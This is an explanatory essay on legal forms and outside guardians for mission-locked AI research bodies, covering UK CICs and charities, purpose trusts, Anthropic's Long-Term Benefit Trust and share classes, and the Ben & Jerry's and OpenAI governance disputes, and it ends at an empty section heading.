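A community benefit society is a corporate body that does business for the benefit of the community. Its members usually have one vote each, however much money they have put in. A society can adopt a statutory asset lock, which its members cannot later remove.

This form might suit a research body with several hundred members, such as scientists who share testing tools, because no investor could buy control of it. It would be a strange choice for a laboratory with seven founders and one large grant. The FCA's *Mutual societies registration function 2025-26* reports that registration time has been cut from 15 days to 10, but only for societies that use model rules. A laboratory with unusual board arrangements would probably need its own rules.

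The simplest alternative is a plain company limited by guarantee, with a clause in its articles that forbids payments to members. It doesn't have to pass a community interest test, file an extra annual report or answer to a special regulator. It can also campaign without limit, so it is the obvious form for a group that wants to change the law on AI.

An ordinary company's promise to remain a non-profit is much weaker than a statutory asset lock, because the company's members can vote to delete the clause. The articles can require a large majority for such a change, as Local Trust's *Information on asset locks* (2021) notes, but this does not help if every member wants the money. A company's articles are essentially a contract between the company and its members, so a funder who is not a member generally cannot enforce them.

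A plain company may still be a sensible place to start, because its members can convert it into a CIC once they are sure of their plans. A funder that wanted a lock in the meantime would have to put one in the grant agreement.

### Tax, funders and a very small regulator

CIC status brings no tax relief, so a CIC pays corporation tax like other companies, even on trading that directly carries out its purposes. At the current main rate of 25%, it would pay £250,000 on a taxable profit of £1m. Donors also cannot use Gift Aid, which lets a charity reclaim the basic-rate tax on a donation.

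Some grant-makers will not fund companies that could pay dividends, and funders tend to prefer CICs limited by guarantee. Even those cannot receive money that a foundation reserves for charities. This restriction would matter a great deal to a laboratory that needed other funders to qualify for a grant like ARIA's.

Founders also can't learn much from the record of existing CICs, although there are plenty of them. The Regulator of Community Interest Companies' *Annual Report 2024 to 2025* (2025) counts 37,081 in March 2025, up from 32,624 a year earlier. The Regulator approved a record 8,376 during the year, and 3,832 dissolved, about 10% of the register. Baroness Anderson (2026), a Cabinet Office spokesperson in the Lords, put the total at over 42,000 in February 2026. The companies that the Regulator chose to profile in the annual report include a group that repairs toasters and lamps and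 another that organises outdoor swims, neither of which has to decide whether to license a dangerous technology.

The dissolution rate is not alarming. Companies House's *Incorporated companies in the UK* (2026) records 156,515 dissolutions between April and June 2026 among about 5.5 million companies of all kinds, or roughly 11% a year. Social Enterprise UK's *Community Interest Company registration growing more than other business forms*, based on research with the University of Worcester, found that CICs dissolved at a lower rate than other businesses over five years, but at a younger age. Only 22% of the CICs that registered when the form began in 2005 still exist, so the choice of a body to receive the assets matters.

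A more serious objection is that hardly anyone checks whether CICs keep to the rules. The Regulator does not actively supervise individual companies and relies heavily on complaints. In 2024/25 it received 36, none of them about asset transfers, and opened no formal investigations. This may be because almost every CIC was behaving well, but the Fundraising Regulator, which handles complaints about how organisations ask for donations, received 73 about CICs in the year to August 2025. The journalist Rob Preston (2026), in *We need pumped up CICs regulation, not a watered-down watchdog*, suspects that most people have never heard of the CIC Regulator.

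The CIC Regulator's office is tiny. The current Regulator, Andy King, also runs Companies House, and Preston reports that nine colleagues help him part-time. The office spent £380,212 in 2024/25, or about £10 per CIC, whereas the Charity Commission's budget is about £220 per charity on Preston's figures. The regulator's March 2026 information pack still describes the limit on dividends per share as in force, more than eleven years after it was abolished.

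This office seems very unlikely to notice if a laboratory sold an exclusive licence for half its value. The office may also not stay separate for long. In an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Companies House* (2025), the minister Justin Madders said the government intended to absorb the office's functions into Companies House.

### Which research bodies should choose this form

A CIC limited by guarantee is probably the better choice for a research body that expects to fund itself from customer fees, such as a firm that tests AI models for their developers. Such a firm has to keep its clients' secrets, its founders will want to be paid directors, and it would have little use for Gift Aid. Its objects should be narrow, because the community interest test will not confine it to safety work, and it should name a charity in the same field to receive its assets.

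A laboratory that depends on donations and grants should normally be a charity if it can share enough of its results to qualify. If it chose another form, it would give up tax relief and some potential funders in return for freedoms it may hardly use.

A laboratory with both kinds of income could be a charity that owns a CIC. The CIC could trade and donate its profits to the charity, as an ordinary trading subsidiary can. But if the charity had to sell the CIC, the buyer would still have to obey the asset lock, whereas the buyer of an ordinary subsidiary would be free to strip out its software and patents.

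## The case for a separate guardian above the research body

A charity's trustees and a CIC's directors decide for themselves what their mission requires, and their regulators rarely challenge those decisions. Supporters of a guardian want an outsider to challenge them, with a veto or power over board seats.

### Why a board should not guard itself

An AI company might offer a laboratory £10m for exclusive use of its next model when the laboratory has enough money for eight more months. If the directors refused, they would have to dismiss people they hired, and the chief executive, who is also a director, would lose her own job. Even honest directors could conclude that the laboratory does more good by staying open than by closing, and they might be right. But they are badly placed to judge, because they would all find it painful to refuse.

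A guardian whose salary, grants and reputation did not depend on the laboratory could judge the same offer only by whether it served the mission. It might rarely need to refuse, since directors who expect an outsider to read the contract will probably negotiate a better one.

Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models, made a more general version of this argument in 2023, when it announced a guardian of its own. Anthropic pointed out that in an ordinary company, only shareholders can elect, remove and sue the directors. Customers and suppliers can protect themselves through their contracts, but members of the public have no contract with an AI company, so they cannot make it compensate them for the risks it imposes on them. A law that allows directors to consider the public does not solve this, because the directors still depend on shareholders for their seats. Anthropic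 therefore gave some of the shareholders' power to people with no financial interest in the company.

A non-profit has no shareholders to worry about, but if its directors are its only members, they answer to themselves.

The argument works only if the guardian does not stand to profit either. A university that takes a share of the laboratory's licence fees would be a poor choice, and so would a foundation with most of its endowment in AI company shares. People who have no stake and still understand the work are harder to find, because many AI experts work for, advise or own shares in the companies that would like to buy it.

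Giving outsiders this much power is risky because they will know less than the board and may misjudge a crisis. The law professor Jesse Fried complained to Fortune (2026) about a similar arrangement at another company, where nobody could easily remove the guardians. Supporters can reply that a guardian does not choose research projects or sign contracts, so it has fewer chances to do harm than a board that answers to nobody.

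### Parent charities and special members

The simplest guardian in the UK is a parent charity that is the research company's only member. The parent holds all the votes, so it can change the company's articles and remove any director. Its trustees have a legal duty to use those votes for the parent's charitable purposes, so charity law indirectly protects the mission. The research company itself could be a CIC, with paid directors and fewer obligations to publish.

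This protection weakens if the same people sit on both boards, or if the parent relies on the laboratory's profits. A careful founder would bar the laboratory's staff and directors from becoming trustees of the parent, and give the parent some income of its own.

Before its 2025 restructuring, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had a version of this structure in which the directors of a non-profit controlled a for-profit subsidiary. In November 2023 they dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. According to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*, he returned five days later, after pressure from Microsoft, other investors and staff who held valuable equity. Two of the three directors who had dismissed him resigned. The directors had the legal power to remove him but could not make the staff and investors accept the decision.

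A founder could also give a guardian a much smaller role. The constitution of a company limited by guarantee could create a special class of membership whose holder can only veto certain changes, such as a new purpose or a merger. In a company with shares, a special share can give the same power. An established charity might accept this role more readily than it would take on a subsidiary, because it would seldom have to act.

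A veto does little about gradual drift. Suppose a research body's objects were "to develop AI that people can safely rely on" and its board spent five years making chatbots more popular. The body would not have changed its objects or merged, so it would not have needed the guardian's permission. A guardian with the power to replace the directors could still intervene.

### Why English law refuses most purpose trusts

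In theory, a purpose trust looks like an ideal guardian. Its trustees hold property to serve a stated purpose rather than to benefit particular people, as in an ordinary trust, so nobody has a private claim on the property. The trustees could hold a laboratory's controlling share or membership and vote only to protect its mission.

English courts will generally not uphold a trust set up for a purpose rather than for people unless the purpose is charitable. They want somebody to be able to take the trustees to court if the trustees ignore their duties. The Attorney General can do this for a charity, but a trust for a private purpose has no beneficiary who could sue.

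One of the leading cases, *Re Astor's Settlement Trusts* (1952), involved something very like a mission lock. Members of the Astor family had put nearly all the shares in the company that owned *The Observer* newspaper into a trust. Its purposes included good understanding between nations and the independence of newspapers. Roxburgh J held the trust void because it had no beneficiaries to enforce it and its purposes were too uncertain for a court to supervise. A non-charitable trust to ensure that AI benefits humanity would probably face both objections.

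The Court of Appeal took the same approach in *Re Endacott* (1960), where a man had left money to a parish council to provide "some useful memorial" to himself. Judges had previously allowed a few kinds of private purpose trust, mostly for looking after graves and animals, and the court declined to allow any new kinds.

*Re Denley's Trust Deed* (1969) offers a limited exception to the rule. Goff J upheld a trust to maintain a sports ground, mainly for a company's employees, because the employees benefited directly enough to go to court themselves and the trust would not last indefinitely. An AI laboratory would struggle to use this exception because humanity is far too large a group to qualify. If the trust named the laboratory's own researchers instead, only people whose jobs depended on its income could enforce it.

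English founders can avoid the problem by making the guardian a charity. They can also use a company limited by guarantee, which can have almost any lawful purpose. But its members could rewrite that purpose, so the founders would need members they trusted more than the laboratory's board.

### Jersey, Guernsey and Delaware

Jersey and Guernsey dealt with the English objection by giving someone the power to sue. The Trusts (Jersey) Law 1984 and the Trusts (Guernsey) Law 2007 allow non-charitable purpose trusts that provide for an enforcer, a person with a duty to make the trustees carry out the purpose. A trustee cannot also be the enforcer.

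The trustees of a Jersey trust could be the controlling member of an English research company. The founders would have to pay for legal advice in two jurisdictions and probably for a professional trustee, and find an enforcer willing to start an expensive lawsuit. This seems like a lot of trouble for a laboratory with one £18m grant, particularly if its purpose is charitable and an English charity could do the same job.

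Delaware, the American state where most large US companies incorporate, also allows purpose trusts by statute. Anthropic used one for its guardian and gave it a purpose that matches the company's own. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the lawyers who designed the trust, explain that the company can enforce it, as can groups of shareholders who have owned enough of the company for long enough.

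Shareholders are an odd choice of enforcers if the trust exists to protect the public. They would have a strong reason to sue trustees who put safety too far ahead of profit, but much less reason to sue trustees who did nothing while the company neglected safety. A non-profit that copied the structure should name an enforcer who cares about the mission, such as another charity in the field.

### Dutch and Danish foundations

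In the Netherlands and Denmark, founders can use a foundation, which is a legal person with no owners or members. Its board runs it, but nobody above the board can vote to change its purpose or distribute its assets.

The Dutch version is the stichting, which can hold a company's shares and vote them in line with its purpose. Its board can amend its articles only if the articles allow this. If the founder leaves out that power, the stichting's purpose is almost as fixed as ARIA's "immutable" one, although a Dutch court can still alter the articles if keeping them would lead to results that the founder could not reasonably have wanted. A court can also dismiss board members who seriously neglect their duties.

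A Danish industrial foundation typically owns a controlling stake in a business, such as the brewer Carlsberg or the drug company Novo Nordisk. The founder cannot take the gift back, and a public authority supervises the foundation and must approve changes to its charter.

The Novo Nordisk Foundation used its voting control of Novo Nordisk to change the company's board in 2025. In October, the company announced that its chair, Helge Lund, and six other independent directors would leave because they and the foundation could not agree on how much of the board to replace. The foundation controlled about 77% of the votes with about 28% of the share capital, so the other shareholders could not have stopped it. Its candidates took over in November, and the foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, also became chair of the company.

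So a guardian with enough votes can replace most of a board within weeks. But this dispute was about how quickly Novo Nordisk should respond to its commercial problems after losing ground in the weight-loss drug market. The foundation gets much of its income from the company, a financial stake that an AI laboratory's guardian should avoid. Sørensen also now leads both the guardian and the board it is supposed to watch. A similar owner of an AI laboratory might watch closely for falling revenue and pay less attention to the quality of the safety research.

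### How Anthropic's trust works

Anthropic's guardian, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, sits above a company that exists partly to make money. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC), so its directors must balance shareholders' returns against the company's stated public benefit (the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term good) and the interests of people the company affects. The trust chooses directors and has no role in ordinary commercial decisions. Anthropic expected it to concentrate on extreme risks, for example by making sure that the company's leaders had a reason to test models for catastrophic dangers rather than rush them to market.

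The trust could originally elect one of Anthropic's five directors, and the company promised that the trust would elect a majority within four years. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the trust had become a majority.

Anthropic then changed its structure again so that it could sell shares to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, sets out how five classes of share divide control and profits.

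| Class | Main holders | Votes | Right to profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the total on general matters | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | On a few limited matters | No |
| F | A company that the seven founders own | 50.1% of the total on general matters | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
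| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | To elect and remove a majority of the board | No |

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November and they began trading the next day, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The National's *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX* (2026) puts the total raised at $107bn, including a $26bn private investment. Anthropic planned to issue the founders' share just before the offering formally closed, which happens when the buyers pay, usually a day or two after trading starts. The new structure should therefore now be in force.

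### Who elects Anthropic's directors

Anthropic's board has seven seats. Before the offering, ordinary shareholders elected two directors: Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president. Investors with preferred shares elected Yasmin Razavi. The trust was entitled to elect the other four, according to the reading of the company's certificate of incorporation in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026). Three of those four were in place: Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis; and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

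Outsiders can't judge how well a guardian chooses directors if they can't tell which ones it chose. Anthropic's announcement of Liddell's appointment did not mention the trust, so loops inferred that the trust had chosen him because the other seats were already filled. Kingston, a business ethics professor, had thought it more likely that the company was counting Daniela Amodei among the trust's directors when it announced the majority.

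The trust still elects four of the seven directors under the new structure. The filing describes the trust as "generally" having authority to elect and remove its directors, so there may be exceptions. The founders' Class F share carries 50.1% of the vote for the other three, so if the founders agree, they can fill all three seats even if every public shareholder votes against them. Investors no longer seem to have a seat of their own.

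Each remaining founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if a majority of them cannot agree, the share votes in the same proportions as the public's Class A shares. A split among the founders would therefore give public investors control of those three seats.

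The founders' power ends only after most of them have gone. If fewer than three remain in their joint company for 90 consecutive days, Anthropic cancels the Class F and Class E shares without payment after a further 450 days, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The board would then split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). Companies have often used staggered terms to slow hostile takeovers, because a buyer cannot replace the whole board at once.

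The trust's four directors could outvote the other three and presumably dismiss the chief executive. The trust cannot do so itself, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. If its directors refused to act, it would have to remove them and find others who would.

A guardian also has to keep its seats filled. Jay Kreps, one of the trust's directors, resigned in May 2026, and the trust had not replaced him by 7 October. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders. The chief executive could break ties unless he had a conflict of interest, so the trust lacked a working majority for more than four months, though it could have restored one with a single appointment.

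### Who the trustees are

The trust is supposed to have five trustees, none with a financial interest in Anthropic. The company chose the first five. Since then, the trustees have chosen their own successors for one-year terms, after consulting the company's directors and chief executive.

Short terms give the trustees a regular chance to drop a colleague who is not doing the job. They could also discourage dissent, because a trustee who wanted to confront the company would need the other trustees' support to keep her seat. Turnover has been high, and only the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, remains from the original five. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, whom Anthropic later welcomed for his background in law and international affairs, had also left by October 2026. The other trustees then were Richard Fontaine, who leads a national security think tank,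 the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs, with the fifth seat empty.

These trustees are eminent, but none is mainly known for technical AI safety. The first group included Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center. Before Stubbs joined, Kingston worried that the trust had come to know more about foreign policy and economics than about the risk of losing control of AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, similarly thinks the trust looks more like a body for good governance than one for AI safety. This matters less if the trust only has to pick sensible directors than if the trustees need to notice that the company is about to release a dangerous model and that their own directors have missed the warning signs.

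The trustees depend on the company for much of what they know. They can request any information that is reasonably appropriate to their purpose, but the company can withhold some of it, for example to protect customers' confidential data or to avoid clearly unreasonable expense. The trust also receives advance notice of certain major decisions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. This gives it time to speak to its directors but doesn't let it veto the decision.

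### Who can overrule the trust

Anthropic's trust has never been fully independent of shareholders. In 2023 its lawyers described three ways to change the trust's powers. The trustees could agree a change with the shareholders or, until the trustees gained the right to elect a majority of the board, with the directors. A large enough supermajority of shareholders could also make a change without the trustees' consent, which the company called a "failsafe". The required supermajority would rise over time, but neither Anthropic nor Morley and colleagues gave a percentage.

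There was a fair argument for the failsafe. Anthropic considered the trust an experiment, and investors would have been reluctant to fund a company that five untested trustees could ruin. But the failsafe also meant that the people the guardian was supposed to restrain could remove the restraint if enough of them agreed.

Who holds this power now is less clear. In the certificate that Anthropic adopted in September 2026, loops found no way for other shareholders to override the trust. Converting the trust's share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent as well as a supermajority of several classes of shareholder. So loops concluded that any power to dismantle the trust must be in the trust agreement. Neither that agreement nor a separate voting agreement, which might bind the trust to choose directors in certain ways, was public.

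However, Mowshowitz concludes from the October filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. This would fit the new Class E shares, which give employees votes on a few limited matters. The trust's share has no expiry date, but The Standard reports that the filing provides for its disappearance. The directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose if that happened.

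If Mowshowitz is right, the power to override the trust has moved from investors to founders and employees. That may be an improvement, because the founders have publicly committed to the mission and each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. But each founder also owned about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20bn at the offering price, and would still keep about $4bn after giving away 80%. The trust was supposed to give the final decision to people with no money at stake, and an override by founders and employees would take it away from them.

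### What a non-profit could copy

A non-profit has no investors to reassure, so it can leave out the shareholder failsafe. It still needs some way to remove a guardian that has become idle or eccentric. The founders could give that power to a second charity, or to a panel drawn from several institutions, none of which would gain financially from the laboratory's work. The panel would rarely meet, and it should probably have to explain any dismissal publicly.

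The power to appoint and remove directors is worth copying, because it lets the guardian respond to bad judgement as well as to forbidden transactions. But the constitution should specify what happens if the guardian fails to use this power. For instance, another named charity could fill any seat left empty for three months. The chief executive should not have a casting vote in the meantime.

A non-profit should also publish every agreement that affects its guardian. Anthropic's trustees might have excellent private terms, but researchers, donors and the public could not rely on protections they were unable to read. Publishing the agreements costs very little, and it would let prospective funders check who could overrule the guardian before they sign a grant.

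If the laboratory is a charity, a guardian can choose its trustees but cannot give them orders. The trustees must act in the charity's interests even when the guardian disagrees. This limits what a bad guardian can do, but it also means a good one has to choose trustees carefully and persuade them.

The guardian also needs its own money. Judging a proposed licence might take an AI specialist and a lawyer several days. If the laboratory pays their fees, its board can weaken the guardian by cutting its budget. The founders could ask the first funder to endow the guardian separately, although an endowment of £1m that paid out 4% a year would provide only £40,000. That might cover one or two serious investigations a year, but not regular supervision of a laboratory that released new models every month.

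For a small laboratory, an established charity with relevant expertise and its own income would usually make a better guardian than a new trust, because it already has staff, a regulator and a reputation to lose. To make sure the charity would do more than lend its name, the founders should ask which of its trustees would read the laboratory's papers, and whether the trustees would be willing to remove a director they knew and liked.

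## The case against relying on legal locks

Charity status, asset locks and guardians all depend on rules holding even when someone could make a great deal of money by breaking them. Some sceptics think the rules will fail under that pressure, or cause harm when enforced. Others think founders should not bind their successors at all, even if the lock works perfectly.

### Guardians who do too little or too much

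Critics usually complain that guardians will be too weak. An AI company needs its investors, technology partners, founders and staff. Many of them own shares, and all of them can press the guardians to put profit first. The guardians gain little by resisting, because there is no agreed way to measure how much they benefit humanity and so nobody can pay them according to it.

Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, accept this complaint but argue that guardians can also do too much. They define guardians as people who choose their own successors, answer only to themselves and can override investors for the sake of a mission. They found only three companies where the guardians' mission conflicted sharply with profit from the start: the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. They exclude Bosch, Mozilla and Patagonia because those companies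 have no investors to override, and Novo Nordisk because its foundation depends on the company's profits.

They worry most about "double trouble", in which guardians harm investors and also bring about the opposite of their own aims. They think this has already happened at two of the three companies.

### What happened at Ben & Jerry's

Unilever, a British consumer goods company, bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000 and agreed to give it a partly independent board. Nine of the eleven seats went to directors who elected and removed one another. These directors had primary responsibility for the company's social mission and could block any use of the trademark that they reasonably thought inconsistent with the brand's integrity. Unilever kept control of finance and operations and appointed the chief executive.

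For about twenty years the directors and Unilever kept their disputes private. The directors say they persuaded Unilever in 2008 not to close a factory in Vermont.

In July 2021 the directors decided that Ben & Jerry's should stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. The company told its Israeli licensee, Avi Zinger, that it would not renew his licence when it expired at the end of 2022. According to Fried and Reiter, Israeli law did not let a company sell in Israel while refusing to sell in the settlements, so pulling out of the settlements apparently meant pulling out of Israel too. The chief executive nevertheless promised to stay in Israel "through a different arrangement", and the directors publicly disowned that promise.

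After the directors tried to end Zinger's sales of the ice cream in Israel and the West Bank, at least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell their Unilever securities, and Zinger sued. In June 2022, Unilever settled by transferring to him the rights he needed to sell the ice cream there permanently, so he no longer needed a licence from the directors.

The directors sued Unilever over the transfer, settled in December 2022, and sued again in 2024 over alleged censorship and missed payments. Unilever denied censoring the company. In December 2025, Unilever completed the spin-off of its ice cream brands as The Magnum Ice Cream Company.

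Magnum quickly changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to impose a nine-year term limit that counted past service, which removed the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two other directors. It also told the remaining independent directors to sign its code of conduct, but they resigned instead. That left only the two directors the parent company had appointed.

In August 2026 a federal judge dismissed seven of the ten claims in Ben & Jerry's second lawsuit against Unilever and part of an eighth. He held that the 2000 agreement gave the independent directors no right to sue on Ben & Jerry's behalf, even over the appointment and removal of directors (Claims Journal, *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism*, 2026). The directors could still challenge the new rules on board eligibility.

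Within days, Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors and said it intended to replace its charitable foundation (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*). The foundation had already joined the lawsuit because, it said, Magnum had stopped funding it. Magnum said it would continue to fund the foundation (Marrow, *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*). The founders, Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield, have since explored a deal to separate the company from Magnum and give employees shares in it. Magnum replied that the brand is not for sale (Mint, *Ben & Jerry's founders explore deal to separate ice cream brand from Magnum*).

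### How much the ice cream case proves

Some of the evidence in Fried and Reiter's paper is weaker than its summary suggests. Fried also discloses in a note to the paper that he was an expert witness in a private arbitration linked to one of the disputes it covers, though this does not make him wrong.

Fried and Reiter blame the directors for billions of dollars in lost market value. Unilever's value fell by almost $10bn around the time of the announcement, but the company also published disappointing results that week, and Fried and Reiter cite a headline that attributes the fall to rising commodity prices.

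The directors also failed only in part. Zinger received the Hebrew trademarks and the right to register Arabic ones, but not the English trademarks. In the 2022 settlement and a later amendment, Unilever promised $5m for humanitarian and human rights organisations, and $2m a year for at least ten years to support Palestinian almond farmers. Fried and Reiter treat this money as a cost the directors imposed on Unilever. The directors would presumably call it progress on their mission, although they later complained that Unilever had not paid all of it.

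*Social Mission Impossible* (2024), an American law review article, blames the parent company instead. It argues that a subsidiary with a social purpose is dangerously exposed when nobody can check its sole shareholder. This fits the facts rather well, since the directors could object to a decision, but Unilever chose the chief executive, controlled the money and gave away the Israeli business. Fried and Reiter call the directors "fully insulated" from investors, yet Magnum removed them from the board within weeks of the spin-off. Fried and Reiter reply that the legality of the removal is in dispute and that for more than four years everyone had behaved as if nobody could remove the directors.

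It is also unclear how much the mission has suffered without the old directors. Cohen says the brand has avoided criticising the Trump administration. A spokesperson told Food Processing (*Ben & Jerry's Shows its New Social Activism*, 2026) that the company had recently campaigned on voting rights, refugees and immigration enforcement, and had named a flavour as part of a campaign against authoritarianism. That is more activism than most food companies would risk, but the brand's owner can now decide which causes are too expensive.

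### OpenAI, and the case for guardians whom investors can remove

The OpenAI case is harder to dismiss, because its non-profit directors had full legal control of the business when they fired Sam Altman in November 2023. He soon returned, and Fried and Reiter point out that several of the researchers best known for caring about safety later left to start competing companies. If the directors acted to make OpenAI safer, they seem to have failed.

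This reading depends on some guesswork. The directors may have had other reasons for dismissing Altman, as Fried and Reiter acknowledge. Nobody knows how safe OpenAI would be today if the directors had done nothing, and some of the researchers might have left anyway.

Fried and Reiter do not expect another crisis at OpenAI soon, but they think the risk will grow because the non-profit's directors still choose their own successors. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, nobody at Unilever would have predicted a fight with the ice cream maker's independent board over Israel two decades later.

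Fried and Reiter therefore prefer guardians whom a large majority of investors can remove, as Anthropic's original design allowed. Guardians who could lose their seats would avoid decisions that most investors considered unreasonable. Investors would hesitate to remove them when humanity was really in danger, partly for fear of public criticism. Fried and Reiter concede that this arrangement makes guardians more likely to do too little. Fried told Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that Anthropic's arrangement had not been tested.

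The argument works best when everybody can see the danger, but most decisions about an AI model will be less clear. Suppose the guardians thought there was a 5% chance that a new model would help someone build a weapon, while the company's engineers put it at 0.1%. Investors who stood to make billions from the model would find it easy to believe the engineers and think the guardians unreasonable.

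### Does the argument apply to a non-profit?

A non-profit research body has no shareholders for a guardian to harm. Fried and Reiter's paper is about the conflict between investors and a mission, and three companies are a small sample even for studying that. The paper does not show that a charity should do without a guardian.

But a guardian could still damage a non-profit's mission, as OpenAI's directors may have done. Ben & Jerry's independent board and OpenAI's directors both lost because other people could carry on without them. Unilever could sell the Israeli business to Zinger, and OpenAI's staff could move to Microsoft.

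A non-profit laboratory with forty researchers could be just as vulnerable. If its guardian removed a popular director for planning to release a risky model, an AI company could offer jobs to the whole team. The guardian would still control the laboratory, but the researchers could build the model somewhere without a guardian. They would have less reason to rebel than OpenAI's staff did, because they would not own shares that might lose value, but they could still double their salaries by leaving.

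This is a reason for a guardian to act early and quietly. It could question a release plan months before the launch, while the plan is still easy to change, and find a possible replacement for a director before dismissing one. A guardian that stays silent until it has to use its most drastic power will probably find that the staff, the funders and the computing supplier have already sided with the director.

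### Why founders should not bind their successors

Unilever and the Ben & Jerry's directors also disagreed about what the mission was. The 2000 agreement let it evolve as long as it stayed consistent with the company's "historical social mission", which the articles described as nonpartisan. The agreement's drafters had probably never considered whether a position on Israel would qualify. Fried and Reiter argue that it did not, because the listed priorities were about matters such as sustainability, charitable giving and a growth hormone for cows. The directors believed that their duty to protect the brand's values covered it.

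The economist Anne-Robert-Jacques Turgot argued in "Fondation", a 1757 article for the French *Encyclopédie*, that founders fool themselves if they expect later administrators to share their enthusiasm. He also thought needs change too much for a permanent foundation to make sense, and noted that Europe was still full of leper hospitals although leprosy had largely disappeared. Turgot wanted governments to be free to reform or abolish old foundations. He preferred associations funded by subscriptions, because subscribers could stop paying when the work was no longer useful.

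John Stuart Mill made a related argument in "Corporation and Church Property" (1833). He wrote that treating an endowment as permanently binding turns what a dead man wanted on a single day into a rule for centuries, even though he might have changed his mind by the next morning. Mill thought a founder's instructions should be respected for about as long as a sensible person could foresee events. After that, the state could redirect the money, preferably to something close to the original purpose.

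Arthur Hobhouse, an English lawyer who had served as a charity commissioner, gave the argument its best-known name in *The Dead Hand* (1880), a collection of his speeches. He wanted all property to have a living owner who could use it for people's present needs, and he did not see why the public should have to accept a gift on whatever terms the donor chose.

Mill argued that a founder's authority should last only as long as his foresight. This argument is stronger for AI than it was for hospitals. Leprosy took centuries to decline in Europe, whereas ARIA gave up its machine-learning agenda about fifteen months after it began looking for founders. If Mill was right, detailed instructions about AI research should perhaps bind people for only three or four years.

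A permanent legal lock can bind an organisation to a rule its founders chose when they knew little about its effects. Suppose that in 2015 the founders of a laboratory had permanently committed it to publishing every model it trained. This would have seemed a good way to stop one company from controlling the technology. As models became more capable, the same rule could have forced the laboratory to publish one that helped criminals break into hospitals' computers.

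However, the argument is much weaker against some locks than others. Researchers may well discover that a technical method is useless or that openness is dangerous, but they are unlikely to discover anything about AI that would justify letting directors buy the laboratory's patents at a tenth of their value. A ban on private profit should remain suitable for far longer than a research plan because it doesn't depend on a prediction about technology.

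The hard cases arise when a board wants to change the mission itself. Its members may have learned something the founders did not know, or a company may have offered them a lot of money. Either way, they will say that circumstances have changed.

### How English law redirects a failed charity

English charity law now reflects much of this criticism. Under the cy-près doctrine (roughly, "as near as possible"), the court or the Charity Commission can redirect charitable property when its original purpose fails or becomes unsuitable. Judges used to require the original purpose to have become impossible or impracticable. Parliament relaxed this rule in 1960, and the Charities Act 2011 now also allows redirection when other bodies adequately provide for the purpose, or when the purpose no longer offers a suitable and effective way to use the property.

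The new purpose must also be charitable. In choosing it, the court or the Commission must consider the spirit of the original gift, the benefit of staying close to the old purpose, and current social and economic circumstances. When the conditions for a change are met, trustees have a duty to seek one.

If a donor left £5m to test the safety of one type of AI system and developers stopped using that type three years later, the trustees could ask to test its replacement instead. They could not use the doctrine to spend the money on a commercial chatbot just because it would earn more. An outsider would have to decide whether the old purpose had become unsuitable, which gives some protection against trustees who only want an excuse to change it.

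Cy-près would not solve every problem of this kind, because it is mainly useful for money that a charity holds on trust for a particular purpose. The members of a charitable company can usually change its general objects by a vote, with the Commission's consent. The doctrine does not apply to a CIC or an ordinary company. Applying for a change also takes time, which an AI laboratory may not have.

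### Broad objects, narrower policies and regular reviews

The laboratory's legal objects should rarely need changing if they state only a goal. Separate policies could set out its current methods, its rules for releasing models and the partners it will work with. The board could change these policies by an ordinary vote and publish its reasons.

Ben & Jerry's had a general mission and eleven listed priorities that could evolve. But its board and its owner, Unilever, had no quick way to settle whether a new position was consistent with the mission, so they went to court. A laboratory's constitution should name someone, such as its guardian, to settle such disputes. Otherwise the board could gradually replace the mission with policies the founders would not recognise.

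The constitution should also require regular reviews, perhaps every year for the policies and every five years for the objects. People from outside the laboratory should carry out the five-yearly review and publish their findings, but they should only be able to recommend changes. An amendment should need the same votes and consents in a review year as in any other, and the existing objects should continue if no change is agreed. Otherwise, anyone who wanted to weaken the mission could wait for the next review.

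Founders persuaded by Turgot could go further and give the laboratory a fixed life. It might close after ten years and pass its assets to a similar charity, unless an outside body decided to renew it. The staff and directors should not make that decision, because their jobs would depend on it. A closing date might also make senior researchers reluctant to join in the eighth year and lead suppliers to refuse long contracts for computing power.

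### What the sceptics would use instead

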